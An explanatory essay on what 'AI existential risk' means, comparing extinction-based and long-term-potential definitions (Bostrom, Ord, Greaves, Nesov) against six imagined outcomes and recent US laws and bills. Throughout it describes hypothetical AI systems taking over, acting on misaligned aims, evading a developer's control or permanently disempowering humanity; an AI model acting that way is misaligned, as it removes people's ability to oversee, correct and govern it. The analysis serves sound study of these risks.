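# What "AI existential risk" means: extinction, permanent disempowerment and the loss of long-run value

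## The terms, and six outcomes to test them on

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI), in the loosest sense, is the risk that AI will end humanity's future or ruin it beyond repair. The novelist Samuel Butler raised the possibility of machines dominating people in 1863, and the mathematicians Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener took it up in the mid-twentieth century. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) sketches this history. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in a 2002 paper. People at AI companies and newspapers now use it too, and those who use it no longer all mean the same thing.

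In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned with a public warning that AI companies were gambling with everyone's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, the research on making AI systems do what people intend, backed him. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", Hubinger wrote, and he put the chance above 10 percent within the next decade, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*. He rated the risk from current models as low, as The New Indian Express reported in *'AI could kill us by decade-end'* (2026), so his fear is about later systems.

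Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI on the forum LessWrong, fears that humanity will survive but permanently lose control over its future. In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* (2025), Nesov argues that advanced AIs will probably let humanity live, and live well. Keeping people comfortable would use almost none of the AIs' resources, and the AIs might care about humans a little, much as humans would want to save a civilisation of intelligent octopuses if doing so were safe and took few resources. But the AIs would keep nearly everything else. Nesov cites an estimate that a civilisation starting from Earth could settle about four billion galaxies, of which humanity would get a tiny fraction. People would live on terms set by the AIs and would never again decide how much of the future was theirs.

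Both fears are called AI existential risk. A guarantee that AIs would keep every living person safe and comfortable would resolve Hubinger's fear, as he stated it, but not Nesov's. The word "doom" is also ambiguous. When people quote a "P(doom)", their own probability that AI leads to doom, some mean literal extinction and others include collapse or loss of control, as Axios pointed out in *Here's how AI could kill us all*.

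### Risks, catastrophes and recoveries

An existential catastrophe is an outcome, and an existential risk is the risk that such an outcome will happen. The philosopher Hilary Greaves treats this distinction as settled in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), but says it is still unclear which events count as existential catastrophes.

People blur the two because even specialists use "risk" in several senses. Kasirzadeh distinguishes four: an unwanted event, the cause of such an event, the event's probability, and that probability multiplied by the harm the event would do. Someone who calls poor testing "a risk" is naming a cause, while someone who says the risk of a wrong answer is 5 percent is giving a probability. If an AI system has a 1 percent chance of giving bad medical advice in each consultation, and bad advice leads to claims averaging $500,000, the risk in the last sense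 is $5,000 per consultation.

The slip can change what a sentence claims. Convergence Analysis, a research group, cites a paper that gave each pandemic starting in a laboratory a one in ten thousand chance of "causing an existential risk". Taken literally, this means that only one such pandemic in ten thousand carries any danger of extinction, which is hard to believe, since any global pandemic carries some. The intended claim was presumably that one in ten thousand would cause extinction. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* recommends using "existential catastrophe" for the outcome, and "extinction" when that is what is meant.

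A global catastrophe does grave damage across the world, but humanity may recover from it. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) called such disasters "endurable", but added that this did not make them acceptable or minor. His examples were a conventional world war and a Nazi-style Reich that lasted ten years. Such a regime would murder people, but humanity as a whole could eventually recover.

So the number of deaths cannot decide whether a catastrophe is existential. Two disasters might kill equally many people, and one might leave the survivors with the knowledge and organisation to rebuild while the other destroyed both for good. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, put the relation into a formula. Let C be a catastrophe on the scale of a whole civilisation in which AI plays a part, and let E be any of three permanent outcomes: extinction, a collapse without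 recovery, or humanity's lasting loss of influence over its future. Write Q for the probability that humanity, once C has happened, avoids all three. Then

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C).

Sienicki and Sienicki give no numbers, so the ones here are invented to illustrate the formula. A person who gives C a 20 percent chance, and thinks such a catastrophe has a 10 percent chance of leading to a permanent bad end for humanity, gets 2 percent from the first term. The second term covers futures in which humanity reaches a permanent bad end without a great disaster, for instance because people slowly hand their institutions over to machines. It could be larger than the first term, and someone who looked only for disasters would miss it.

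Whether to call a slow decline a "catastrophe" is partly a matter of taste. Kasirzadeh quotes the philosopher Toby Ord as reserving the term for a single decisive event, and argues against him that many smaller AI-driven disruptions could weaken a society until a modest shock causes an irreversible collapse. Their views are closer than they seem, because Ord dates a disaster with delayed effects by its point of no return, which may come long before the worst of the harm. Convergence Analysis would allow for cases in which nobody notices when that point passes.

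### Takeover, misalignment and lock-in

An AI takeover happens when AI systems gain decisive control over the world against human wishes or without human consent. It does not require a revolt. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* describes people voluntarily granting AIs a little more power at each step until the AIs control the future, an outcome nobody had agreed to.

An AI system is misaligned when it acts on aims that differ from the ones its makers or users intended. This doesn't require malice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al., 2026) says that misalignment makes humans more likely to lose control. However, a misaligned system may be too weak to take anything over.

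Lock-in happens when an arrangement of power, values or institutions becomes effectively permanent. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) argues that if people permanently lose control of AI, the result might be a locked-in dystopia, or a locked-in world in which humans no longer matter, rather than extinction. A human government could also lock in its own rule.

### Four questions for any definition

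A definition of existential catastrophe has to specify whose loss counts, what they lose, how permanent the loss must be, and, for AI risk, whether AI must be the cause. People who use different definitions can argue for a long time even if they agree about what will happen. Nesov makes a similar complaint in *Levels of Doom* (2025), saying that when people conflate extinction with disempowerment, they find it hard even to disagree properly.

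Writers differ on whose loss counts. Hubinger's remark was about humans. Bostrom's definition refers to "Earth-originating intelligent life", which could include an AI. *Are existential risks just about humanity?* quotes a passage in which Ord extends "humanity" to any new kinds of moral agents that people give rise to. Kasirzadeh also says "humanity", mainly because most of the literature and the public debate do. Nesov counts whatever minds grow out of present human civilisation, even if few or none of them are biological humans. Nesov excludes alien AIs unless those minds, on reflection, would accept them as a good part of their own future. Greaves sees no reason why the survival of unrelated aliens elsewhere in the universe should make the end of life from Earth less of a catastrophe.

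What is lost can be roughly divided into lives, control and value, which get harder to measure in that order. Deaths can be counted. Sienicki and Sienicki represent control with a number between 0 and 1 for humanity's effective influence over AI and human institutions, though they concede that the scale isn't calibrated. The number doesn't show how that influence is spread among people or which decisions they can still contest. For Sienicki and Sienicki, people must still be able to challenge important decisions and change the rules, but they needn't supervise every machine. Value is the hardest to measure because two people may agree on every fact about a future and still disagree about how good it is.

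Permanence is also a difficult criterion because nobody can observe it. Suppose a dictator takes over the world with the help of AI, and the regime looks unshakeable. An observer a year later would naturally call this an existential catastrophe, but as Greaves points out, the observer cannot know that the regime will not fall. Whether it counts as one could be defined by how history turns out or by what one could reasonably expect at the time. Collapse raises the same problem. A society's failure to rebuild after three hundred years does not show that it never will, and a claim that it never will needs some account of what stands in the way.

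People use "AI existential risk" to cover more than rogue machines. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) reports a common division of AI risks into misuse, where people do harm with AI; misalignment; and structural risks, where harm comes from interactions among many people and systems, with no single one to blame. It also argues that humans can lose control without any AI gaining it, if AI disrupts society badly enough. A strict definition of AI existential risk might include only catastrophes in which AI systems act against human wishes, while a loose one might include any catastrophe that would not have happened without AI, even one that a human tyrant planned entirely.

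### The six outcomes

The six outcomes below show how the answers to these questions can differ, and later sections explain how each definition classifies each outcome. The descriptions are deliberately brief and don't indicate how likely the outcomes are.

1. AIs take over and kill every human within a few years. This asks for more than a very large disaster. People live in scattered places and depend on modern infrastructure to very different degrees, so the AIs would have to reach the last of them, and Sienicki and Sienicki insist that a story about wrecked institutions does not by itself get that far. No human descendants of any kind live on. The AIs do, and the description leaves open whether they have experiences or do anything worthwhile with the universe.

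2. AIs take over and kill most people, and the rest win back control and rebuild. Billions die. The recovery may take centuries, and the new societies need not resemble the old ones, so long as their members can again run a civilisation and steer it.

3. AIs hold power for good, and humans live well but cannot leave the solar system. This is a version of Nesov's future. People may be healthy and live a very long time, with whatever comforts a superintelligence (an AI far beyond human ability) can make out of the matter it allots them. What they cannot do is grow into the equals of the AIs in charge, because that would take matter and energy that they do not have. In a discussion under *Low P(x-risk) as the Bailey for Low P(doom)* (2025), one participant offered this case as one that people classify differently. Another thought it absurd to lump the loss of resources that nobody has or counts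 on today together with immediate and violent death.

4. A human dictatorship that AI keeps in place lasts for good. The AI does as its masters tell it throughout, so there is no AI takeover, and some humans do decide the future, though very few. In the version that Greaves describes, an oppressive regime rules the entire world and most of the people who ever live under it live badly.

5. People freely become other kinds of minds, or give way to them. The new minds might be genetically altered humans, copies of human minds running on computers, or AIs. *Homo sapiens* may eventually disappear without anyone having killed anyone. "Freely" carries a good deal of weight here. *Levels of Doom* gives one account of what it would take: biological humans have the resources and the freedom to become something more, only those who want to do so, they direct the change themselves, and those who prefer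 to stay as they are keep enough to live on. People could also choose freely and choose badly. Ord imagines a world in which humans deliberately replace themselves with machines that cannot feel, without realising how much less valuable the machines are. The outcome therefore has two versions, one in which the successors have experiences and one in which they have none.

6. Humanity lives near today's level until Earth becomes uninhabitable, and never does more. There is no disaster along the way. Generation after generation lives about as well as people do now, perhaps for hundreds of millions of years, and nobody settles another world. Bostrom's word for a near relative of this is "plateauing", in which progress levels off, possibly somewhat above the present level but far below what technology would allow. It might come about by accident or by choice, and Ord's example is an irrevocable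 decision to give up further technological progress. In that case advanced AI would enter the story only as something that people had decided never to build.

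## Existential risk as human extinction

The narrowest definition counts only human extinction as an existential catastrophe, which makes the existential risk from AI the chance that AI will cause the death of every human. Hubinger's warning that AI could kill all humans fits this definition. Many people new to the term "existential risk" understand it this way, as do some specialists. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 Cambridge review, uses "existential risk" and "extinction risk" interchangeably.

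### The case for the narrow definition

In ordinary English, an existential threat is a threat to something's existence. A government that calls a war existential means that the country may not survive it, and citizens would feel tricked if the government meant only that the economy would grow more slowly afterwards. Likewise, people who hear that AI poses an existential risk to humanity will think that humanity might die out. Few will guess that the speaker means humans may never settle other galaxies.

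This argument is weaker than it looks. Ordinary usage requires that something stop existing, but that could be a self-governing human civilisation as easily as the human species. A country, for instance, can cease to exist when a neighbour annexes it, even if all its citizens survive. Public figures also use "existential" loosely. The research organisation RAND noted in its *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024) that Lloyd Austin called climate change an existential threat when he was US defence secretary. He was probably not predicting human extinction.

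A better argument is that people can apply the narrow definition without agreeing on values. Whether any humans are alive is a question of fact, and people with opposite views of the good life would answer it in the same way. Permanence is hardly a problem either. Dictatorships are hard to classify because people have to guess whether they will last, but an extinct species doesn't recover. (An AI civilisation with a store of human DNA might in principle bring people back, but this is a remote possibility.) No human could confirm an extinction after the event, but it would still be a fact that a non-human observer could establish.

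*Democratising Risk*, a critique of the field of existential risk studies, recommends that researchers study catastrophe and extinction separately from the ethics of human existence. It argues that an influential approach in the field rests on moral assumptions that don't represent what people in general want. Abstract definitions hide these assumptions, which can then distort which risks researchers work on and which policies they recommend. The narrow definition suits this separation well, because a biologist could estimate the chance that an AI-designed virus would kill everyone without first deciding how much a future of trillions of people would be worth.

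Nearly everyone thinks human extinction would be bad, though Greaves lists some who might not. Some philosophers hold "person-affecting" views, on which, roughly, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody, and people who never exist do not count as somebody. Others care far more about preventing suffering than about adding happiness, and a world without people would have no human suffering. Others think humans harm other animals so much that an early end to humanity would be good on balance.

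Most of these doubts concern the absence of people after extinction. They are much less of a reason to be calm about AI causing that absence by killing some eight billion people, most of whom want to live. Someone with a person-affecting view can object to the killing as strongly as anyone, but may deny that killing everyone would be vastly worse than killing nearly everyone. There is wide agreement that extinction would be bad, but much less agreement about how bad it would be.

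### In public statements and in law

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, published a one-sentence statement that "[m]itigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its many signatories included Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, who ran OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The organisers deliberately kept the statement short, and wrote in a preamble that people can find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, as quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023).

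The sentence doesn't define extinction, and the signatories may not all have meant the same thing by it. But in the press release, Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, treated extinction as a separate danger from disempowerment. He listed disempowerment with misinformation and malicious use as an immediate risk, and then turned to the possibility that future AIs would threaten human existence.

The word "extinction" has a plain meaning, which makes the warning easy to challenge. In the same week, a professor of AI replied in Freethink's *If we're going to label AI an "extinction risk"* that extinction is a very specific event and needs a very specific explanation. The risks on the center's website included manipulated news, oppressive regimes and a humanity that can no longer govern itself. The professor could see how extinction might follow only from the use of AI in weapons, and even there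 the details were missing. The professor may have been wrong about the other risks, but the signatories had warned of extinction, so they could not answer by pointing to other kinds of harm. Had they warned of "existential" risk in a wider sense, they could have replied that a lasting oppressive regime was already an example.

The US Congress wrote the narrow sense into law in December 2022, when it passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act as part of a defence bill. The U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* defines existential risk as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human ...". It separately defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that would "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". A permanent world dictatorship would therefore be at most a global catastrophe under the Act, regardless of its effect on the long-run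 future.

The rest of the Act groups "global catastrophic and existential threats" together, and the category covers any threat that could destroy critical infrastructure or do significant harm to civilisation. The examples are asteroids, supervolcanoes and "emerging technologies", among others, and the last phrase includes AI without naming it. An earlier Senate version of the bill mentioned threats that could "lead to human extinction", but those words are not in this part of the law as Congress passed it. A threat can therefore qualify even if it could not kill everyone. RAND's researchers, who carried out the assessment that the Act called for, used an even broader definition, in which existential risk involves harm to well-being and to the stability of institutions as well as deaths.

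AI-specific laws have mostly addressed harms much smaller than extinction. *California SB 53* (2025) defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model, one of the most powerful AI models, will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than a billion dollars in damage. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the law covers, for example, harm from a model that helps someone make a biological or nuclear weapon or that evades its developer's control. Fifty people are about one in every 160 million alive today. The low threshold is practical because a court can establish after an incident that it was met, which would be impossible after human extinction.

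Several people drafting federal rules in 2026 took a similar approach. A June draft, the Great American AI Act, largely followed the state laws' definition of catastrophic risk, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. *Congress moves at tech pace* reported that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan and four cosponsors introduced the core of that draft in July as the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in October, had the same threshold of 50 people or a billion dollars, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026).

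Other proposals concern control. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligent AI, before releasing its full text (Axios, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence to include any system that could "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity". The ban would therefore cover an AI that could seize power but would leave everyone alive. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main federal proposals as they stood in early December. All three would let the government block dangerous models, and one, the SAFE AI Act, would also let it require companies to maintain "specified levels of meaningful human oversight".

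Campaigners have had less need to choose a definition. A coalition of organisations warned the Senate of "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity" in a letter that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published in September (ARI, 2026). The coalition did not define "existential". It wanted binding safety standards and independent audits, which might help against both extinction and loss of control.

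### What counts as extinct

In its plainest sense, human extinction means that the population has fallen to zero. Some researchers use the term more loosely. The organisers of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which specialists and skilled forecasters debated such risks and estimated their probability, counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people remained alive, a threshold RAND cites as an example of the looser usage.

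Such a threshold is presumably used because a tiny remnant may be unable to recover. The survivors could be scattered, short of food and too few to keep up the skills they need. But no single number can separate the groups that will recover from those that will not. If 4,000 people survived together in a fertile valley and their descendants rebuilt, the event would still count as extinction under the tournament's rule. If 20,000 survived in hundreds of isolated bands that all died out within a century, the population might stay above 5,000 for decades even though the species was already certain to die out. This probably matters little for forecasting, because few disasters would kill all but a few thousand people and then stop, but it matters more for the definition. The narrow definition was supposed to avoid predictions, and calling a group "too few to recover" is a prediction.

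A delayed extinction is also harder to attribute to a cause. RAND points out that the collapse of civilisation could lead to extinction later, because the survivors could no longer deflect an asteroid or would still have access to nuclear materials or dangerous pathogens. Suppose AI destroys civilisation this century and an asteroid kills the last people fifty thousand years later. AI would be part of the reason humanity went extinct, but few people would have called the asteroid an AI risk.

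A species can also disappear without anyone dying early. If its members change so much over many generations that biologists would classify them as a new species, the old species is gone, even though its line of descent never ended. Palaeontologists call this pseudoextinction. Technology might do the same to humans much faster, through genetic engineering or by copying minds onto computers.

Whether humanity would then have ended depends on what humanity is, and RAND describes a wide range of views. Some people would say it continues as long as later beings descend from today's humans in some way, even if they live underground, on another planet or inside a computer. Others think it would end with the loss of human bodies, a recognisable human culture, the freedom to do meaningful things, or Earth itself. On a demanding enough view, humanity would already be extinct if some manipulative power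 had taken away people's free will, even with billions of people still alive. This stretches "extinction" to cover what most people would call disempowerment, and checking for survivors could not establish whether it had happened.

### Greaves's repair

Greaves starts with the obvious definition, here called the species definition, on which an event is an existential catastrophe if and only if it is the extinction of the human species. She asks why the end of this species would matter more than the end of another, from an impartial point of view that does not favour humans for being human. She gives two reasons that do not depend on human DNA: humans have a greater capacity for well-being than most other animals, and their intelligence has let them develop technology that raises living standards, supports a far larger population and might one day take them to other planets.

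The species definition has two faults. One is that it covers extinction at any time, and humanity is bound to die out eventually, if only in the heat death of the universe, when no usable energy remains. If people lasted as long as physics permits, it would make no sense to call their end a catastrophe that somebody should have prevented. Greaves therefore adds the word "premature" to limit the definition to early extinction.

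The other fault is the word "species". If humans evolved so far that biologists would class their descendants as a new species, that alone would not be a concern. Greaves argues that replacement by another species, or by AIs, also need not be a catastrophe from the impartial point of view, as long as the newcomers have the intelligence and sentience that made humans special. Many people would dispute this about AIs. Her definition therefore replaces "the human species" with "intelligent and sentient life on Earth", where sentient beings are those that can have experiences, such as pleasure and pain.

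The phrase "on Earth" also needs changing. If Earth became uninhabitable while people flourished on other planets, the relevant kind of life would not be extinct, because where people live has no moral importance in itself. Replacing it with "Earth-originating" solves this and also prevents unrelated aliens from counting as survivors. Greaves's resulting definition is "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life", which can be called the sentient-life definition.

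The sentient-life definition repairs both faults but loses the narrow definition's main attractions. Anyone could apply the species definition by looking for living people, but applying the sentient-life definition requires knowing which minds are sentient, and nobody has a reliable test for that in AIs. Suppose that AIs kill every human and then spread through the galaxy. Under the sentient-life definition, this is an existential catastrophe only if the AIs are not sentient, because otherwise intelligent, sentient life from Earth survives. That would astonish most people who worry about extinction, since every human is dead either way, so the argument from ordinary meaning supports only the species definition.

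"Premature" is also harder to define than it looks. A person's death is premature compared with a normal lifespan, but humanity has no normal lifespan. If the standard is the heat death of the universe, almost any extinction is premature, even one a billion years from now. If the standard is instead what humanity could reasonably hope for, people will have to agree on what that is, and the narrow definition was attractive because it seemed to avoid such arguments.

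In a footnote, Greaves goes further and writes that even if non-sentient AIs wiped out humanity, this need not be an existential catastrophe, provided the AIs went on to create large numbers of other beings with good lives. She values humanity's survival mainly as a means to a long future with many such lives.

### Outcomes about as bad

If that is what matters, it can be lost without extinction, which is Greaves's main objection to both definitions. Besides the oppressive world regime, she gives two examples. In one, a nuclear war or a pandemic reduces humanity to a small population living at subsistence level, and advanced technology never returns. In the other, extreme climate change permanently reduces the number of people Earth can support, without hastening extinction.

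Some invented figures show how close such cases can come to extinction. Suppose humanity would otherwise last another million years, with eight billion people alive at any time, each living for 80 years. That makes about 100 trillion future lives. Immediate extinction would prevent them all. A permanent collapse to 80 million people would prevent 99 trillion, and the remaining trillion people would be poor. Yet the narrow definition puts this collapse in the same class as a disaster from which humanity recovers within a generation.

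This example depends on adding up lives, which a person-affecting philosopher may refuse to do. But Greaves observes that even people who doubt that extinction would be very bad are likely to see some of the outcomes that the narrow definition leaves out, such as a permanent tyranny, as enormous catastrophes.

The omission could also mislead someone choosing between policies. A treaty might cut the chance of extinction from AI from 3 percent to 1 percent by giving one government control of all advanced AI, but create a 20 percent chance of a permanent dictatorship. In the narrow sense, the treaty would reduce existential risk by two-thirds, and the risk of dictatorship wouldn't be counted. The United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction uses a definition that would cover at least some such cases. RAND quotes that definition as including "the irreversible end of development" as well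 as extinction.

Defenders of the narrow definition can accept all of this and still ask for a different term. They can agree that a permanent tyranny would be terrible but deny that it would be extinction. A new term for everything about as bad as extinction would prevent people from mistaking a claim about tyranny for a claim about everyone dying. Greaves has some sympathy with this argument, but she points out that it is an objection to the label. The broader concept would still need a definition under its new name.

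She also suggests that the old name can be justified because the broader concept does concern the existence of something, namely a flourishing future for humanity. This is ingenious, but it would let almost anything count as existential. A company's missed sales target, for example, would threaten the existence of a record year. Her other reason for keeping the word, continuity with existing writing, is more convincing. Philosophers have used "existential" in the broad sense since 2002, and changing the term now would make two decades of their work confusing to read.

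People who use "existential catastrophe" to mean extinction could also be asked to use a different term, since English already has the word "extinction". The signatories of the 2023 statement used that word, and readers understood them. If "existential catastrophe" means the same thing, it adds only a chance of misunderstanding and leaves the larger class of permanent disasters without a name. But keeping the term for that larger class helps only readers who know the broad sense, and many of the people who now hear about existential risk from AI do not.

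### Verdicts on the six outcomes

| Outcome | Species definition | Sentient-life definition |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AIs kill every human | Existential catastrophe | Existential catastrophe only if the AIs are not sentient |
| 2. AIs kill most people, and the rest recover | No | No |
| 3. AIs rule for good, and humans live well in the solar system | No | No |
| 4. A human dictatorship lasts for good | No | No |
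| 5. People freely become other minds or give way to them | Existential catastrophe once no *Homo sapiens* remain | Existential catastrophe only if the successors are not sentient |
| 6. Humanity stays near today's level until Earth becomes uninhabitable | Existential catastrophe, at the very end | Depends on what "premature" means |

The first three outcomes all begin with an AI takeover, but only the one without survivors counts under the species definition. Anyone who uses this definition therefore needs a view on whether a takeover would kill everyone. Excluding the second outcome can seem callous, since billions of people die in it, but the definition concerns only whether humanity continues. Under the tournament's threshold, the second outcome would count if the number of survivors ever fell below 5,000, even though their descendants rebuilt.

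The narrow definition differs most sharply from the wider ones on Nesov's future, the third outcome. Humans there have lost nearly everything they might have had, but under the narrow definition this is not an existential catastrophe because they have not gone extinct. The dictatorship doesn't count as one either, however cruel it is, as long as humanity survives.

Under the species definition, the fifth outcome, a free and gradual change, counts the same as a massacre. Adding "with no descendants of any kind" would avoid this if the new minds count as descendants of humans, but people would then have to decide whether an AI can be a descendant. Neither descent nor consent matters under the sentient-life definition, so if the successors have no experiences, the outcome is an existential catastrophe even though everyone chose it.

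Under the species definition, the sixth outcome is an existential catastrophe only because every possible future eventually is. Under the sentient-life definition, whether it is one depends on what "premature" means. The people in this outcome could have moved to other planets but stayed on Earth for as long as it could support them, so their extinction is premature if the standard is the heat death of the universe, but not if it is how long Earth could support them.

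## Existential risk as the loss of humanity's long-term potential

Greaves notes that most of the specialist literature defines existential catastrophe as the loss of humanity's long-term potential, which is broader than extinction. Potential here means roughly what humanity and its descendants could still achieve. Extinction destroys all of it, and the permanent tyrannies and collapses that the narrow definition leaves out may destroy nearly all of it.

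### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

The term has had this broad sense from the start. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom sorted risks by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. He called risks without recovery "terminal", and included outcomes other than death, such as a lifetime prison sentence for one person or permanent enslavement for a whole people. An existential risk is a terminal risk for everyone, one that could "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

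Bostrom divided the possible disasters into four kinds and took some of their names from the T. S. Eliot poem in which the world ends with a whimper. His 2013 paper, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, used four more sober names that correspond roughly to the old ones.

| 2002 | What happens | An example from 2002 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bang | Intelligent life from Earth dies out in a fairly sudden disaster | A superintelligence, told to solve a mathematical problem, turns the solar system into a calculating machine | Human extinction |
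| Crunch | People survive but never develop into "posthumanity" | Civilisation collapses and cannot rebuild because the easily mined coal and oil are gone | Permanent stagnation |
| Shriek | Posthumanity arrives, but in a form that leaves out most of what is possible and desirable | A small group controls the first superintelligence and imposes its own values on the world | Flawed realisation |
| Whimper | A posthuman civilisation slowly and irrevocably loses what people value | A race to settle space favours whoever spends everything on sending out more probes | Subsequent ruination |

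Bostrom uses "posthumanity" to mean a society of beings who, through technology, have far greater abilities and much longer lives. The 2013 version of his scheme refers instead to "technological maturity", a state in which a civilisation has nearly all the technological power possible. This version depends less on the view that people should be enhanced, but it still assumes that staying at a low level of technology would be a great loss.

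AI can lead to more than one of these. In the 2002 paper, a superintelligence with badly chosen goals causes a bang if it wipes out humanity, and a shriek if it takes over and remakes the world to suit those goals. Calling human extinction a bang here is odd given Bostrom's wording, since the machine is itself intelligent and comes from Earth. In a footnote, he also considers a superintelligence that holds humanity back indefinitely, much as in Nesov's future. He would call this a shriek, unless the machine was too limited to count as a form of posthumanity.

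The 2013 paper also contains the most quoted definition: an existential risk is one that threatens the premature extinction of intelligent life that originated on Earth, or "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development".

### A regime that might fall

Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, tested definitions on two imaginary regimes. In one, a totalitarian government takes over Earth and watches everyone so closely that nobody can rebel. It lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano produces so much ash that farming fails for decades and everybody dies. If only extinction counts, the existential catastrophe is the eruption, whereas Bostrom's definition puts it at the takeover. Bostrom's definition seems right here, because the takeover did the worst of the damage and left humanity bound to die out from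 one cause or another.

The other regime leaves people a slight chance of escape, and Bostrom's definition doesn't make clear whether this takeover is an existential catastrophe. It seems to be one, because people have the same reasons to prevent it as in the first case. But if they escape and recover, the loss was not permanent.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord conclude that potential comes in degrees. They define an existential catastrophe as "an event which causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value". The expected value of the future is the value of each possible future multiplied by its probability, all added together. A takeover that leaves a slight chance of escape destroys most of it. If that chance later disappears, most of the remainder goes too, and on their account humanity has suffered two existential catastrophes. If people escape instead, they have had an "existential eucatastrophe",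 an event that makes the expected value of the future much greater. (J. R. R. Tolkien coined "eucatastrophe" for the sudden happy turn at the end of a fairy tale.)

Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, returned to the word "potential" and shortened the definition to "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". He has a very long future in mind, since Earth should stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years and a civilisation that reached other worlds might have trillions. Ord writes, "Losing our potential means getting locked into a bad set of futures". These could be a world without people, a world without civilisation, or a world whose civilisation is intact but terrible.

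### Why one category?

Human extinction, a collapse that leaves a few million subsistence farmers, and a lasting police state with a large population are very different outcomes. The best reason to put them in one category is that each permanently prevents nearly everything good that the future could have held. If humanity could have had millions more generations, almost all of the loss falls on those later generations. Whether people in the first century after the catastrophe are dead, starving or oppressed matters enormously to them, but it changes the total loss rather little.

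This argument will not persuade someone who gives little weight to distant generations, but Bostrom also has a more practical one. People usually learn to handle dangers by trial and error, as they have with car accidents and epidemics. They see what happens, limit the damage and do better next time. Extinction or an unshakeable tyranny would leave no chance to do better, so people must foresee such disasters and pay for prevention in advance.

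Arepo criticises the vocabulary of longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a moral priority. Arepo thinks the category of existential risk mixes two questions that people should ask separately: how long civilisation lasts, and how good life in it is. *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions* (Arepo, 2022) points out that a civilisation could last until the end of the universe and still count as an existential catastrophe just because life in it was much worse than it might have been. Separate estimates would be clearer, but anyone deciding on a treaty like the one imagined earlier, which lowers the risk of extinction while raising the risk of dictatorship, would still need a common scale to compare the two.

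### What "potential" could mean

Ord deliberately leaves open how the range of possible futures determines humanity's potential. Greaves considers three answers and rejects two of them.

Greaves objects to defining humanity's potential as the value of the best future that is still possible. Under that definition, an existential catastrophe is an event after which even the best possible future is much worse. But Greaves argues that hardly anything ever becomes strictly impossible. Even after extinction, a quantum fluctuation could in principle restore humanity, so the best possible future would be as good as before. One could consider only realistic futures, but "realistic" presumably means "probable enough", so the definition would then depend on probabilities after all.

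Greaves makes the same point without the physics in a case she calls "Dictatorship with narrow escape hatch". A totalitarian regime takes over the world, and its technology makes it very likely to last until humanity dies out. People still have about a 1 percent chance of overthrowing it.

Some invented numbers help here. Let a good future be worth 100, a lasting dictatorship 1 and extinction 0, and suppose that before the takeover their probabilities were 70, 10 and 20 percent. The expected value of the future was then

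0.7 × 100 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 70.1.

After the takeover, the good future has a probability of 1 percent and the dictatorship 99 percent, so the expected value is

0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.99.

The takeover has reduced the expected value by about 97 percent, but the best possible future is still worth 100. Humanity has therefore lost none of its potential, if potential means the value of the best possible future.

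With the same numbers, Cotton-Barratt and Ord's second catastrophe is not automatic. If the regime eliminates the chance of escape, expected value falls from 1.99 to 1, a loss of slightly less than half of what was left. If the chance of escape had been 2 percent, the loss would have been about two-thirds.

"Potential" might instead mean the expected value itself. Greaves thinks this is the right reading, but it makes "potential" redundant, and she would rather people said "expected value".

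Potential could also mean the expected value of the future if humanity acts as well as it can. People use the word in a similar way when they say that a gifted student who never works has potential. Greaves objects that many existential catastrophes are catastrophes because nobody expects humanity to act well afterwards. For example, a world dictatorship could end tomorrow if the dictators stepped down and everyone helped to build something better, so under this definition it would hardly be a loss.

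Her objection is weaker in the case of an AI takeover. If "humanity" does not include the AIs in charge, people might behave perfectly and still achieve nothing, so their potential would be lost on this reading too. But then whether a tyranny destroys humanity's potential would depend on whether the tyrant is human, which is hard to defend.

### Greaves's formula

To make the expected-value definition exact, write V for the value of a possible history of the world and p for the probabilities of those histories before some event C. Write E[V, p] for the expected value. Let p_C be the probabilities after one has adjusted them for C's happening, and p_X the probabilities after one has adjusted them for humanity's immediate and painless extinction. C is an existential catastrophe if

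E[V, p] − E[V, p_C] > α × (E[V, p] − E[V, p_X]).

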